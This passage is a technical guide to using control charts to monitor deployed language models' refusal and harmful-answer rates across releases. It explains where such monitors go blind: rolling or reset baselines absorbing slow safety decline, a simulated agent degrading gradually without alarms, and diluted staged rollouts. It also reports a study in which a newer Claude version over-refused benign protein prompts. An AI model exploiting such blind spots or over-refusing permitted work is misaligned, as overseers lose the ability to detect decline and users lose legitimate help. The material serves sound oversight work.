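*Autocorrelated Data* (Wheeler, 2017) begins with ten viscosity measurements from a distillation column: 473, 450, 464, 459, 450, 462, 481, 456, 451 and 447. Their average is 459.3, so the first two deviations from it are 13.7 and −9.3, and their product is −127.4. The nine products of consecutive deviations add up to −78.4, and the ten squared deviations add up to 1,092.1. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.07.

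Ten points give a very imprecise estimate of autocorrelation. For n independent points, the standard error is about 1/√n, so about 95% of estimates fall within 2/√n of zero. That range is ±0.63 for ten points and ±0.4 for the usual baseline of 25.

A true autocorrelation of 0.3 will therefore usually go unnoticed. The estimate also tends to be too low in short series, because the operator subtracts the baseline's own average instead of the true mean. With 25 points and a true value of 0.3, the estimate averages about 0.21 and exceeds 0.4 only about one time in six, so a result inside the band after 25 days is not evidence of independence. The operator needs about 100 points for an 80% chance of detecting an autocorrelation of 0.3.

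Autocorrelation at lag 7 is even harder to estimate, since 25 days contain only 18 pairs of points a week apart. If the operator has kept the raw answers from earlier releases, they can combine several baselines. The operator subtracts each baseline's average from its points, multiplies the paired deviations within each baseline, and divides the sum of these products by the sum of the squared deviations. Five baselines of 25 points reduce the error band to about ±0.18, although the downward bias remains.

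An operator can roughly estimate autocorrelation from two estimates of sigma: the ordinary standard deviation and the average moving range divided by 1.128. The estimate is one minus the squared ratio of the second to the first. For Wheeler's viscosities, the two values are 11.0 and 11.4, which give −0.08, almost the same as the direct estimate of autocorrelation. If the moving-range estimate of sigma is much smaller than the ordinary standard deviation, the data contain positive autocorrelation, a step or a trend.

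### Runs on one side

The AR(1) process is the simplest model of a series whose deviations persist. Each deviation from the mean is a fixed fraction φ (phi) of the previous one plus fresh noise:

xₜ = φxₜ₋₁ + eₜ

The correlation between points k days apart is φᵏ, so the lag-1 autocorrelation is φ. With φ = 0.5, half of today's deviation carries over to tomorrow on average, and a quarter to the day after.

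For Rule 2, the first step is to find how often neighbouring points fall on the same side of the centre line. If sigma is 1, tomorrow's deviation can be written as φx + √(1 − φ²)z, where x is today's deviation and z is independent noise with the same distribution. On a graph with x on one axis and z on the other, every direction from the origin is equally likely. The points for which both days are above the centre line form a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin φ, out of a full circle of 2π. An equal wedge contains the points for which both days are below. The probability of sharing a side is therefore:

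s = 1/2 + arcsin(φ)/π

This is 0.5 for independent points, 0.597 for φ = 0.3 and exactly two-thirds for φ = 0.5.

The second step uses an approximation. It treats the sides as a Markov chain, in which the next point's side depends only on the side of the latest one. Rule 2 then needs eight matches in a row, each with probability s, and the ARL is:

ARL = 1 + 1/s + 1/s² + … + 1/s⁸

With no autocorrelation (s = 0.5), this gives the usual 511 points. The figure falls to 332 for φ = 0.1, 152 for φ = 0.3 and 75 for φ = 0.5. An autocorrelation too small to detect in a 25-point baseline can therefore more than triple the number of false alarms from Rule 2.

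The approximation is slightly too optimistic. After several points above the centre line, the latest is probably some distance from it, so the probability that the next point stays above is greater than s. For φ = 0.5, the chance that a third point falls on the same side as the previous two is 0.685, not 0.667. Allowing for this distance gives ARLs of about 140 for φ = 0.3 and 63 for φ = 0.5. *The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length* uses a similar simplification for another type of chart, treating its running score as a random walk with correlated steps.

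Autocorrelation also makes the centre line less accurate. The mean of 25 independent points has a standard error of 0.20 sigma, but with φ = 0.5 the standard error is 0.34 sigma, about the same as for nine independent points. An error of that size would raise the chance that nine given points all fall on the same side of the centre line from 0.39% to 1.6%, even if the later points were independent.

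### Trends, alternation and clusters

Rules 3 and 4 depend on whether successive changes in the series go in the same direction. In an AR(1) series, two successive changes have a correlation of −(1 − φ)/2. For independent points this is −0.5, because an unusually high point tends to be followed by a fall. With φ = 0.5 it is −0.25. The chance that two successive changes go in the same direction then increases from 33% to 42%, and the chance of a reversal drops from 67% to 58%.

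These differences compound over a long pattern. Rule 3 requires five changes in the same direction. With φ = 0.5, the chance that six given points form a trend is about 1.2%, four times the figure without autocorrelation. Rule 4 requires twelve reversals in a row, so its probability falls from 0.46% to about 0.1%.

Rules 5 and 6 are triggered by several points far out on the same side of the centre line, which positive autocorrelation also makes more common. If today's point is more than two sigma above the line, the chance that tomorrow's will be too is 2.3% for independent points and 18% with φ = 0.5. For points more than one sigma above the line, the chance rises from 16% to 39%.

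### When sigma comes from moving ranges

Autocorrelation alone doesn't change the chance that a point falls outside three-sigma limits, which is still 0.27% for each point of an AR(1) series if the operator knows the true sigma. But the points outside come in clusters, so the average wait for the first is slightly longer than 370 points. *Guaranteed Conditional ARL Performance in the Presence of Autocorrelation* (Weiß, Steuer and colleagues, 2017) shows that the limits must then be slightly narrower than three sigma to give an ARL of 370.

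The damage to Rule 1 comes from estimating sigma. *Design Strategies for Individual and Moving Range Control Charts* (1994) recommends the moving range over the ordinary standard deviation, because it measures short-term variation. But when neighbouring points are similar, the differences between them understate how much the whole series varies. The variance of the difference between two neighbours is:

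σ² + σ² − 2φσ² = 2σ²(1 − φ)

The average moving range and the estimate of sigma are therefore both multiplied by √(1 − φ). With φ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.71 of the true value, so the nominal 3-sigma limits are actually at 2.12 sigma. About 3.4% of points then fall outside them instead of 0.27%.

| | φ = 0 | φ = 0.3 | φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: share of points outside the limits, with sigma from moving ranges | 0.27% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
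| Rule 2: ARL, Markov approximation | 511 | 152 | 75 |
| Rule 3: chance that six given points form a trend | 0.28% | about 0.6% | about 1.2% |
| Rule 4: chance that fourteen given points alternate | 0.46% | about 0.2% | about 0.1% |

Autocorrelation affects the ordinary standard deviation much less. With 25 baseline points and φ = 0.5, the estimate is only about 4% too small on average, which would put about 0.4% of points outside the limits. Its disadvantage is still that any shift during the baseline period inflates it.

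Underestimating sigma also affects the rules that count points near the centre line. With φ = 0.5 and sigma estimated from moving ranges, only 52% of points fall within one estimated sigma of the line, instead of 68%. Rule 7 will hardly ever give an alarm, while Rule 8, which needs eight points outside that band, becomes far more likely to give one. Even without clustering, the probability of a Rule 8 alarm would rise from 0.01% to 0.28%.

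Maragah and Woodall simulated this problem in *The effect of autocorrelation on the retrospective X-chart*, using small baseline samples and limits based on moving ranges. Positive lag-1 autocorrelation increased the number of false alarms, while negative autocorrelation could make the limits so wide that significant shifts went undetected. An operator could cause negative autocorrelation by alternating daily between two different halves of a prompt set. With φ = −0.3, the limits would be 14% too wide.

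### Studies of run rules under dependence

Alwan, Champ and Maragah (1994), in *Study of Average Run Length for Supplementary Runs Rules*, simulated AR(1) series to find how autocorrelation changes the in-control ARL of the extra run rules. They examined individuals charts with limits calculated from either moving ranges or the sample standard deviation. The comparison is useful for the rules that depend on sigma, because autocorrelation affects the two estimates very differently.

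Bower set the limits from the true mean and sigma rather than estimates. Rule 1's alarm rate must therefore have stayed at 0.27% whatever the autocorrelation, and Rule 4 alarms became rarer. So Rules 2 and 3 caused the whole increase in the combined alarm rate, from 0.87% with independent points to 2.30% at a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5.

Bower's figure would probably have been higher for an AR(1) process. He specifies the lag-1 autocorrelation but not how quickly the correlation fades after that. Adding the rates of the separate rules gives about 2.8% for an AR(1) process with φ = 0.5. For a series in which only adjacent values are correlated, such as a two-day rolling average of independent daily values, it gives 2.3%, which matches his result.

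In *On the Individuals Chart with Supplementary Runs Rules under Serial Dependence*, Oh and Weiß (2020) studied a third kind of dependence, a discrete autoregressive process in which each point repeats the previous value with probability φ and is otherwise a fresh draw. They chose it because a Markov chain then gives the run lengths exactly, and they derived explicit formulas for common run rules. A dashboard could produce such a series by repeating yesterday's figure whenever the daily job fails.

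For Rule 2 the calculation is short. Two neighbouring points share a side with probability (1 + φ)/2, which is 0.75 when φ = 0.5, and the formula for the ARL above is now exact. It gives 37 points, so the three kinds of series have very different ARLs although their lag-1 autocorrelation is the same:

| Series with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5 | ARL of Rule 2 |
|---|---|
| Two-day rolling average of independent days | about 97 |
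| AR(1) process | about 63 |
| Each value repeats the previous one half the time | 37 |

An operator who knows only the lag-1 correlation can therefore expect Rule 2 to give between five and fourteen times as many false alarms as it would with independent points. The correlations at lags 2 and 3 help narrow this range, because they are zero for the two-day average but 0.25 and 0.125 for the other two series. The AR(1) series and the repeating series have the same correlations at every lag, but the repeating series is easy to recognise because its values recur exactly.

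Besides causing false alarms, serial correlation may reduce the rate of true alarms on traditional charts, according to Winkel and Zhang's study of biochemical quality control, *Serial Correlation of QC Data on the Use of Proper Control Charts*.

### Wheeler's case for ignoring moderate autocorrelation

*Myths About Shewhart's Charts* (Wheeler, 1996) disputes that autocorrelation is a serious problem and lists the need for independent observations as one of four myths. Wheeler argues that all data from production processes are autocorrelated to some degree, and that control charts had worked with such data for more than 60 years. He notes that Shewhart himself used autocorrelated data as early as page 20 of his first book, in an example where people went on to find and remove assignable causes. Wheeler sees the chart as a tool for making decisions that doesn't depend on a probability model,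 and the purpose of analysis as "insight rather than numbers".

SAS's *Strategies for Handling Autocorrelation* places him at one extreme of the debate and quotes his 1991 view that autocorrelation contaminates the usual limits only when it becomes excessive, "say 0.80 or larger". Engineers at the opposite extreme use autocorrelation to predict the process and adjust it continuously. A third group removes the autocorrelation with a statistical model and charts what is left.

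Some of the evidence supports Wheeler, at least for Rule 1. Weiß and colleagues tested a method that sets limits from the ordinary standard deviation and widens them so that only 10% of charts have an in-control ARL below 370. When the method ignored autocorrelation and used 100 baseline points, the share of charts with an ARL below 370 was 11% for φ = 0.2, 16% for φ = 0.4 and 35% for φ = 0.8. Ignoring autocorrelation therefore did limited harm up to about φ = 0.4.

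But Wheeler recommends the individuals chart with limits from moving ranges, and a threshold of 0.8 is much too high for that chart. With φ = 0.7, about 10% of points fall outside the limits when nothing has changed. Even with φ = 0.3, a daily chart has four to five such points a year instead of one. SAS's *Autocorrelation in Process Data* gives an example with 100 measurements of a chemical process, in which autocorrelation makes a conventional chart's limits seem too tight. After modelling the autocorrelation, SAS concludes that the process is in control.

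His argument is even weaker for Rule 2. The historical record of Shewhart's three-sigma limits doesn't cover that rule, and a better estimate of sigma can't help because the rule doesn't depend on sigma. An autocorrelation of 0.3 already cuts the rule's ARL from 511 points to about 140.

Wheeler could reply that many of these alarms are not really false, because something causes a process to wander and an engineer may be able to find it. This argument is convincing when the prompt set is fixed, since separate daily runs should then be nearly independent. Autocorrelation in those runs suggests that the provider's software or the judge is changing, which the operator would want to know. The argument is less convincing for live traffic, where users' interests will always change slowly. The operator can't remove that cause and mainly wants to know whether the model has changed.

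The number of false alarms also depends on the number of charts. An engineer who reviews 25 past points on one chart with Rule 1, moving-range limits and φ = 0.2 should expect about 0.2 false alarms, too few to worry about. An operator who runs Rules 1 to 4 on twenty daily charts should expect about five a month, rising to more than thirty if every chart has φ = 0.5 and moving-range limits.

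## Resetting the baseline when the model is updated

Autocorrelation can make a stable series look as if it has changed, but when developers release a new version of the model, they change the series intentionally.

In the earlier set of 1,000 fixed prompts, the model refuses 90 on average, with a sigma of 2.24. If a new version refuses 108, every daily count is about eight sigma above the old centre line. Rule 1 gives an alarm on the first day and Rule 2 on the ninth, and both continue every day while the old line stays. These alarms are correct but useless, since the operator already knew about the release. They also hide later faults. If a broken filter adds ten more refusals a month later, the chart will show the same alarms as the day before.

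Smaller changes produce intermittent alarms. After a lasting shift of two sigma, the latest nine points all fall on the shifted side of the old center line on about 81% of days. After a shift of one sigma, this happens on only 21% of days, and the operator could easily conclude, wrongly, that the process keeps going in and out of control.

A model's refusal rate has no fixed mean to return to across releases, because each version inherits much of its behaviour from earlier ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour differs less within a model family than between families. On ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, the over-refusal rate rose only from 6.62% for Meta's Llama-2-7B to 8.61% for Llama-3.1-8B. But a new version can differ sharply from its predecessor. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which covers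 eight releases, the updated GPT and Claude models refused much less often than the versions they replaced, while the newer Qwen model refused more often.

A random walk is a simple model of such a series. Each version's rate is the previous version's rate plus a random step that is equally likely to go up or down. In this model, the next nine versions have a 37% chance of all staying on one side of the starting level, compared with 0.39% for nine independent points around a fixed centre line. Even with enough releases to apply run rules, long one-sided runs would be normal.

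The operator therefore needs to check separately whether the release changed the metric and whether anything has changed since. The operator can check the first by comparing the two versions directly, and the second by using a control chart with a suitable baseline.

### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

To compare two versions, the operator sends the same prompts to both and records what each did with every prompt. In the example, the counts might be:

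| | New version refuses | New version answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version refuses | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| Old version answers | 30 | 880 | 910 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

McNemar's test uses only the 42 prompts that the two versions treated differently. If the release had no effect on the refusal rate, each of these prompts would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, so about 21 would be newly refused. The test statistic compares the actual split with that expectation:

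(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 7.71

On a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, this gives a p-value of about 0.005. (The exact binomial version, which is safer when few prompts changed, gives 0.008.)

An unpaired test treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different prompts, although both versions received the same ones. It is weaker than the paired test because it counts differences between prompts as noise. The difference of 18 refusals has a standard deviation of 13.4 in the unpaired test, but only √42, or 6.5, in the paired test. The unpaired p-value is about 0.18, and most operators would conclude that the release had made no clear difference.

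McNemar's p-value is about whether the refusal rate would also rise on other prompts like these. The evidence of a change on these 1,000 prompts is even stronger. If both versions have a sigma of 2.24 refusals, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of 3.2, so a difference of 18 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) used this test on three successive versions of Claude Opus. They sent each version the same 141 prompts about protein design, five times each, and a panel of three models from other companies labelled the answers. Taking the majority result for each prompt, they found no difference at all between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of a split that uneven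 would be about one in four million.

The list of changed prompts was more informative than the p-value because it showed that 21 of the 23 new refusals were on benign prompts, about ordinary human proteins. The refusal rate on benign prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6%, while the rate on the most dangerous prompts had already been 100%. Nearly all the refusals by Anthropic's models had the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a few standard refusal templates. They attribute the effect to Anthropic's whole service because the comparison can't show whether the model or a filter around it had changed.

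The count of prompts is a safer basis for the test than the count of single answers, because five answers to one prompt aren't independent of each other. Counting single answers in the same study gives 112 new refusals against one reversal, which looks even more decisive than the prompt count.

A paired comparison can also miss important changes. If a release makes the model refuse 21 prompts it used to answer and answer 21 it used to refuse, the refusal rate stays the same and McNemar's test detects no change. If the newly refused prompts are harmless and the newly answered ones are harmful, the model has become less helpful and less safe. The operator should test harmful and harmless prompts separately and read the answers that changed.

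Some prompts' results change by chance. In the example, the model refuses 20 prompts half the time, so about ten of those results would change between two runs of the same version. These changes are equally likely in both directions, so they don't bias the test, but they make real changes harder to detect. Running each version several times and taking the majority result removes most of them, except on prompts the model refuses about half the time.

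The test is practical even for small sets. Six newly refused prompts with no reversals give a p-value of 0.03. An operator who compares twenty categories at every release needs a stricter threshold. With the Bonferroni correction, a category must have at least ten changed prompts, all in the same direction, to reach significance. The operator should run both versions over the same days, through the same route and with the same judge. This has to be done before the provider retires the old version.

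### Choosing a baseline for the new version

Hospital and industry guidance is mostly consistent on what to do after a deliberate change. The Clinical Excellence Commission's *Statistical process control chart*, guidance for hospitals in New South Wales, tells teams to test improvements and then establish new control limits. The trade site iSixSigma advises teams whose process has become worse to fix the problem if they can and keep the old limits, because the process should return to its earlier state. If the change is permanent, they should calculate new limits from data collected after it.

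Zwetsloot and colleagues call regular maintenance of a chart Phase III. They would update the limits only if the process appears stable again and the difference is large enough to matter in practice. They also suggest that more frequent false alarms could be a reason to review the baseline. This needs care for a safety metric, because an operator who mistakes real alarms for false ones could reset the baseline and stop the real alarms.

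An operator can compare each new point with several kinds of reference:

| Reference | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New baseline for each release | Changes since the release | The effect of the release itself, and losses that add up over several releases |
| Fixed reference from one chosen version | The total change since that version | New faults, if the release has already moved the rate far from the reference |
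| Rolling baseline of recent points | Sudden changes | Slow changes, and any lasting change once the baseline has absorbed it |
| Absolute limit | An unacceptable level | Any deterioration that stays below the limit |

A new baseline for each release is usually best for the daily chart of a fixed prompt set. Its main disadvantage is the time it takes. Opus releases in 2026 came 57 days apart on average, so a baseline of 25 daily points would take more than two-fifths of the time between releases. Xie points out that a change like a model update may force an operator to suspend statistical guarantees and rebuild them under the new conditions. The chart's false-alarm rate is unknown until those guarantees are rebuilt.

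An operator who buys access to a model can avoid much of this delay by collecting the baseline before switching users to the new version. The operator sends the fixed prompts to the new version every day while users stay on the old one, so the control limits are ready at the switch. Running the prompts several times a day shortens the wait further, if results vary no more between days than within a day.

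Self-starting charts are another option. Zwetsloot and colleagues explain that these charts begin monitoring after only a few points and update their limits after every point that gives no alarm. But their performance depends heavily on the early estimates, so poor ones can affect the chart for a long time. Other researchers recommend adding a full retrospective analysis once enough data are available.

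A baseline is valid only for the interface it was collected through. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a model that refused, in all fifteen runs through one interface, to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations. The same version gave a score of 25 every time through the API. An operator who collects a baseline through the API and then monitors the consumer app could therefore see a large shift even if the model has not been updated.

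### What a rolling baseline absorbs

A rolling baseline seems to make resets unnecessary, because its limits follow the model automatically. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt tested this in *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* by simulating small groups of AI agents that exchanged information about a changing environment. A chart with a fixed baseline raised repeated alarms as the agents learned, even though this learning was ordinary and desirable. A rolling baseline of the latest 200 steps followed the learning and avoided most of these alarms.

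The researchers then made one agent start answering questions with a fixed phrase instead of the information it had stored. The rolling chart detected this change when it was abrupt. When it was slow, the chart's limits moved with it, and the chart raised few alarms while the other agents gradually became less accurate.

They also proved a more general result for independent data. A chart with a rolling baseline can detect a lasting shift of any size only until the baseline consists entirely of points from after the shift. From then on, the chance of an alarm is the same as if there had been no shift. They add that methods that accumulate evidence over many points have the same weakness if their reference comes from recent data.

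On a daily refusal chart, the effect is large even with a fairly long baseline. If the centre line is the average of the last 30 days and sigma is known, Rule 1 has only about a one-in-four chance of giving an alarm for a lasting one-sigma shift before the centre line reaches the new level. With a fixed centre line, Rule 1 would eventually detect the shift, after 44 days on average.

The simulations support rolling baselines for systems that are supposed to keep learning. This support doesn't extend to a deployed model whose weights stay the same between releases, because its results on a fixed prompt set should not drift. The case for a rolling baseline is stronger for live traffic, because users' interests change. An operator could use a rolling baseline on live traffic to detect sudden faults and keep a fixed prompt set to detect slow ones.

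### Small losses at every release

Setting a new baseline at each release can hide a gradual decline in safety, just as a rolling baseline can. Suppose an operator has 1,000 harmful prompts, and the model answers 20 of them harmfully. At each release, five prompts start getting harmful answers and two stop, a net increase of three. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.45, so the operator accepts the release and sets a new centre line. The daily chart then shows a stable process at 2.3%, then at 2.6% after the next release, and so on.

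After eight such updates, the model answers 44 of the prompts harmfully, more than twice as many as at the start. No single comparison was close to significant, and the chart gave no alarm. But the change is obvious if the operator compares the latest version with the first. If 32 prompts now get harmful answers that didn't before, and eight no longer do, the p-value is about 0.0002.

Drug researchers call this gradual loss bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last approved one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same process for diagnostic software. Its policies accepted an update if it improved either sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and neither fell by more than five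 percentage points.

In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one of the two measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one it lowered. Each update looked like an acceptable trade, but ten would lower both measures by 6.25 points. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version let both measures decline significantly. Policies limited the decline when they compared each update with all previously approved versions and controlled the total error from repeated testing.

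Comparing only with the original version isn't enough either. In another simulation, the proposed updates first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The policy that compared them with the original version did worst, performing much like one that approved everything. Once the software had improved, the original was an easy standard to meet, so the policy approved updates that undid most of the gains. Comparing with the latest version gave the best average performance here.

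These simulations were about medical software, but their lesson about choosing a reference applies equally to a language model. At each release, the operator should compare the new version with the one it replaces, the original and the best version so far. Providers retire old versions, so the operator needs to keep every version's raw answers to the fixed prompts to make these comparisons.

Published differences between successive versions are a poor substitute for measuring a new baseline. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports safety results as small changes, such as −0.08% for unjustified refusals. It also says that Google had improved its evaluations, so the results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

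An absolute limit, set in advance at the maximum tolerable rate, is a simpler way to protect against cumulative losses, because it doesn't move when the baseline does. In the example, a limit of 3% would stop the fourth update, which raises the rate to 3.2%. In Garcia-Lorite and Merino's framework, the operator can similarly compare a model's answers with an externally defined benchmark as well as with its own past behaviour.

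The limit has to be strict enough to matter. Even so, it can't replace comparisons with earlier versions, because a model that starts at 0.5% could become almost six times as harmful before reaching a limit of 3%. The operator should also average several runs before comparing the rate with the limit, or a version close to the limit could pass or fail by luck. If the operator raises the limit after a version fails, someone should have to justify the change in writing, since it has the same effect as resetting the baseline.

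### Staged rollouts

Providers often release a new version to a small share of users first. If a share w of requests goes to the new version, the overall rate plotted on the chart is (1 − w) times the old version's rate plus w times the new version's. While w is small, a serious fault in the new version can therefore have little effect on the chart.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions a comparable case of partial exposure. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse and went unnoticed for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. Suppose a fault like this triples the refusal rate on the affected requests, from 1% to 3%. The overall rate rises by only 0.32 percentage points. In the earlier example of live traffic, that is about three sigma if the operator labels 100,000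 conversations a day, but only one sigma with 1,000, in which case Rule 1 would take about six weeks to detect it.

A provider can avoid this dilution by recording which version answered each request and charting the versions separately. If it assigns users to versions at random, it can also compare the two groups on the same day, so that news events, weekends and other changes in traffic affect both groups alike. Because the versions answer different prompts, this comparison needs many more conversations than a test that runs both versions on the same fixed prompts.

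Customers usually can't see which version answered. If the provider assigns whole accounts to a version, the operator's test account may move to the new one weeks before or after most users do. If it assigns individual requests, the fixed prompts will also be split between the two versions. In the example, an even split would give an average of 99 refusals. Responses to prompts that the two versions treat differently would also vary from run to run, which would increase sigma from 2.2 to between 3.5 and 4.

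A baseline from this period would be wrong in both respects. When the rollout finished, the count would settle at 108, more than two sigma above the centre line, and Rule 2 would soon give an alarm for a change the operator already knew about. So the operator should start the new baseline only after the rollout is complete, and rely on the absolute limit until then.

### Unannounced changes by the provider

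An operator can't reset the baseline on the right day if nobody announces the change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often models change unannounced. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints from ten providers. They recorded the log probabilities of the reply's first token, which show how likely each possible first word or word fragment was. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, but they respond to very small changes in its weights.

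The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate was 2.2 for Fireworks and zero for the 19 OpenAI endpoints. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. No provider confirmed a specific change, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

Their alarm rule compared each day's measurements with the previous day's, and signalled only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also exceeded a fixed size. Requiring both conditions avoids false alarms on noisy endpoints and on very quiet ones. But because the rule compares neighbouring days, it could easily miss a change that a provider introduced gradually over several weeks.

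Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. The 2026 study doesn't need them. It looks for prompts on which the model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two tokens. At the lowest temperature setting, even a tiny change in the model can make it favor one of them. The method compares later answers with a fixed initial sample, so the baseline doesn't shift as the model gradually changes. However, it requires control of the temperature, which Anthropic's October 2026 API version no longer allows.

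Both methods detect that something has changed, but not whether the model has become less safe. They are useful for a safety chart because they can date the change. The operator can then take the stored answers from before that date, run the fixed prompts again and apply McNemar's test, just as for an announced release. If the refusal rate has hardly changed, the old baseline can stay. If it has changed and the provider won't reverse the update, the operator needs a new baseline, but should first compare the current rate with the original version's rate and the absolute limit.

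## Choosing a scheme that holds false alarms to a set rate

Once the baseline matches the current version of the model, the operator can choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and design the charts to meet it. Operators who start from a ready-made list of rules find out their false-alarm rate only afterwards.

### From a monthly budget to an ARL

The conversion takes one line:

ARL per chart = number of charts × points per chart each month ÷ false alarms allowed each month

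An operator who runs 20 charts with one point a day each and will accept one false alarm a month needs an average run length (ARL) of 20 × 30 ÷ 1, or 600 points per chart. With Rule 1 alone and independent, normally distributed points, that requires limits at 3.14 sigma.

The false-alarm budget doesn't have to be split equally among the charts. If the two most important charts each have an ARL of 120 points, together they produce half a false alarm a month. The other eighteen produce another half if each has an ARL of 1,080. Rule 1 then takes about 20 days to detect a one-sigma shift on the important charts and 96 days on the others.

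Most research uses an in-control ARL of 200 or 370, but Zwetsloot and colleagues advise choosing it based on the consequences of false and missed alarms in each application. With a fixed prompt set, a false alarm can take very little effort to check because the software can run the prompts again. Suppose it does this whenever a point falls more than 1.79 sigma from the centre line, and alerts somebody only if the second run is also that far out on the same side. If the two runs are independent, the in-control ARL is 370 days, as with Rule 1, but a one-sigma shift takes 22 days to detect on average instead of 44. The software repeats the run on only 7% of days when the metric hasn't shifted.

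### Delays at the same ARL

Using fewer rules is the simplest way to reduce false alarms. Rules 1 and 2 together have an in-control ARL of 217 points and detect a one-sigma shift after an average of 17 points. Dropping Rule 2 raises the in-control ARL to 370 points and the average detection delay to 44. On a daily chart, the operator would avoid less than one false alarm a year but learn of a one-sigma shift almost four weeks later. For a two-sigma shift, dropping Rule 2 delays detection by only about a day.

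The operator can also keep a run rule and move its lines. Klein did this for two simple rules, placing the lines so that each rule had the same in-control ARL as Rule 1. The table also includes a CUSUM chart and an EWMA chart that Klein cites from earlier work, both explained below. All the figures assume independent, normally distributed points and a shift that begins when the chart does.

| Shift in the mean | Rule 1 | Two in a row beyond 1.78 sigma | Two of three beyond 1.93 sigma | EWMA | CUSUM |
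|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 370 | 370 | 370 | 370 |
| 0.5 sigma | 155 | 108 | 101 | 41 | 35 |
| 1 sigma | 44 | 26 | 23 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 sigma | 6.3 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 3 sigma | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | about 2.2 | 2.5 |

Without raising the false-alarm rate, a better run rule cuts Rule 1's delay in detecting a one-sigma shift by almost half, and EWMA and CUSUM charts cut the remaining delay by more than half. For large shifts, the delays are nearly the same.

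A two-of-three rule should signal when *at least* two of the three points are beyond the line. Riaz and colleagues show that, on a chart of sample variance, a rule requiring exactly two has a 44% chance of signalling when the true variance doubles, but only 12% when it quadruples and 0.4% when it rises tenfold, because these larger increases usually put all three points beyond the line.

### EWMA and CUSUM charts

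An EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) chart plots a running average that gives most weight to recent points:

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

Here xₜ is today's rate, and z starts at the centre line. With λ = 0.25, the weights are 25% for today's rate, 19% for yesterday's and 14% for the day before that. After the first few points, the limits are L × sigma × √(λ/(2 − λ)) on either side of the centre line. The EWMA in the table has λ = 0.25 and L = 2.9, so its limits are 1.10 sigma from the centre line. With a smaller λ, the chart detects small shifts sooner and large ones later.

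A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up deviations from the centre line, after subtracting an allowance k from each. If yₜ is today's deviation in sigmas, the upper sum is:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

A second sum does the same for falls. The chart gives an alarm when either sum exceeds h. The operator usually sets k to half the shift that matters most, so k = 0.5 suits a one-sigma shift. With that k, h = 4.77 gives an ARL of about 370. The common choice of h = 5 gives an ARL of 465, according to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*.

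In the earlier invented series, the refusal rate has a centre line of 10% and a sigma of 1 percentage point, and it begins to rise on day 24. Starting both charts that day gives:

| Day | Refusal rate (%) | EWMA (limit 11.10) | Upper CUSUM (limit 4.77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10.1 | 10.03 | 0 |
| 25 | 10.3 | 10.09 | 0 |
| 26 | 10.6 | 10.22 | 0.1 |
| 27 | 10.9 | 10.39 | 0.5 |
| 28 | 11.2 | 10.59 | 1.2 |
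| 29 | 11.1 | 10.72 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 11.4 | 10.89 | 2.7 |
| 31 | 11.3 | 10.99 | 3.5 |
| 32 | 10.8 | 10.94 | 3.8 |
| 33 | 12.3 | 11.28 | 5.6 |

Both charts give an alarm on day 33, three days before Rule 1. Rules 2, 3 and 6 give alarms up to five days earlier than the charts, but they belong to a set of eight rules that gives a false alarm about every 70 points.

The CUSUM also helps estimate when the change began and how large it is. The upper sum was last at zero on day 25, so the rise probably began around then. To estimate the new mean, the operator divides the sum by the number of days since it was last at zero, adds k, converts the result from sigmas to percentage points and adds it to the baseline mean. Here the estimate is 10 + 0.5 + 5.6/8, or 11.2%.

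After fixing a fault, the operator may want the chart to be more sensitive in case the fix didn't work, and can do this by starting both sums at h/2 instead of zero. With h = 5, this cuts the average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 10.4 points to 6.4 and lowers the in-control ARL only from 465 to 430.

This sensitivity also causes more false alarms when the centre line is wrong, because an error in the centre line looks just like a small shift. An error of 0.2 sigma, typical with 25 independent baseline points, lowers Rule 1's in-control ARL from 370 to 308 and the CUSUM's to about 160. The textbook chapter describes a remedy by Gandy and Kvaløy, who resample the baseline to find limits that give at least the intended ARL with 90% probability. For an EWMA with λ = 0.2 and 100 baseline points, their method raises L from 2.94 to 3.38.

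The chapter repeats their finding that wider limits delay detection only slightly. It illustrates this with one simulated series that gave an alarm at the ninth point, which is weak evidence. If the estimate of sigma is right, the new limit is 1.13 sigma from the centre line. After a one-sigma shift, the EWMA settles around 1 sigma, below that limit, so the delay must grow noticeably.

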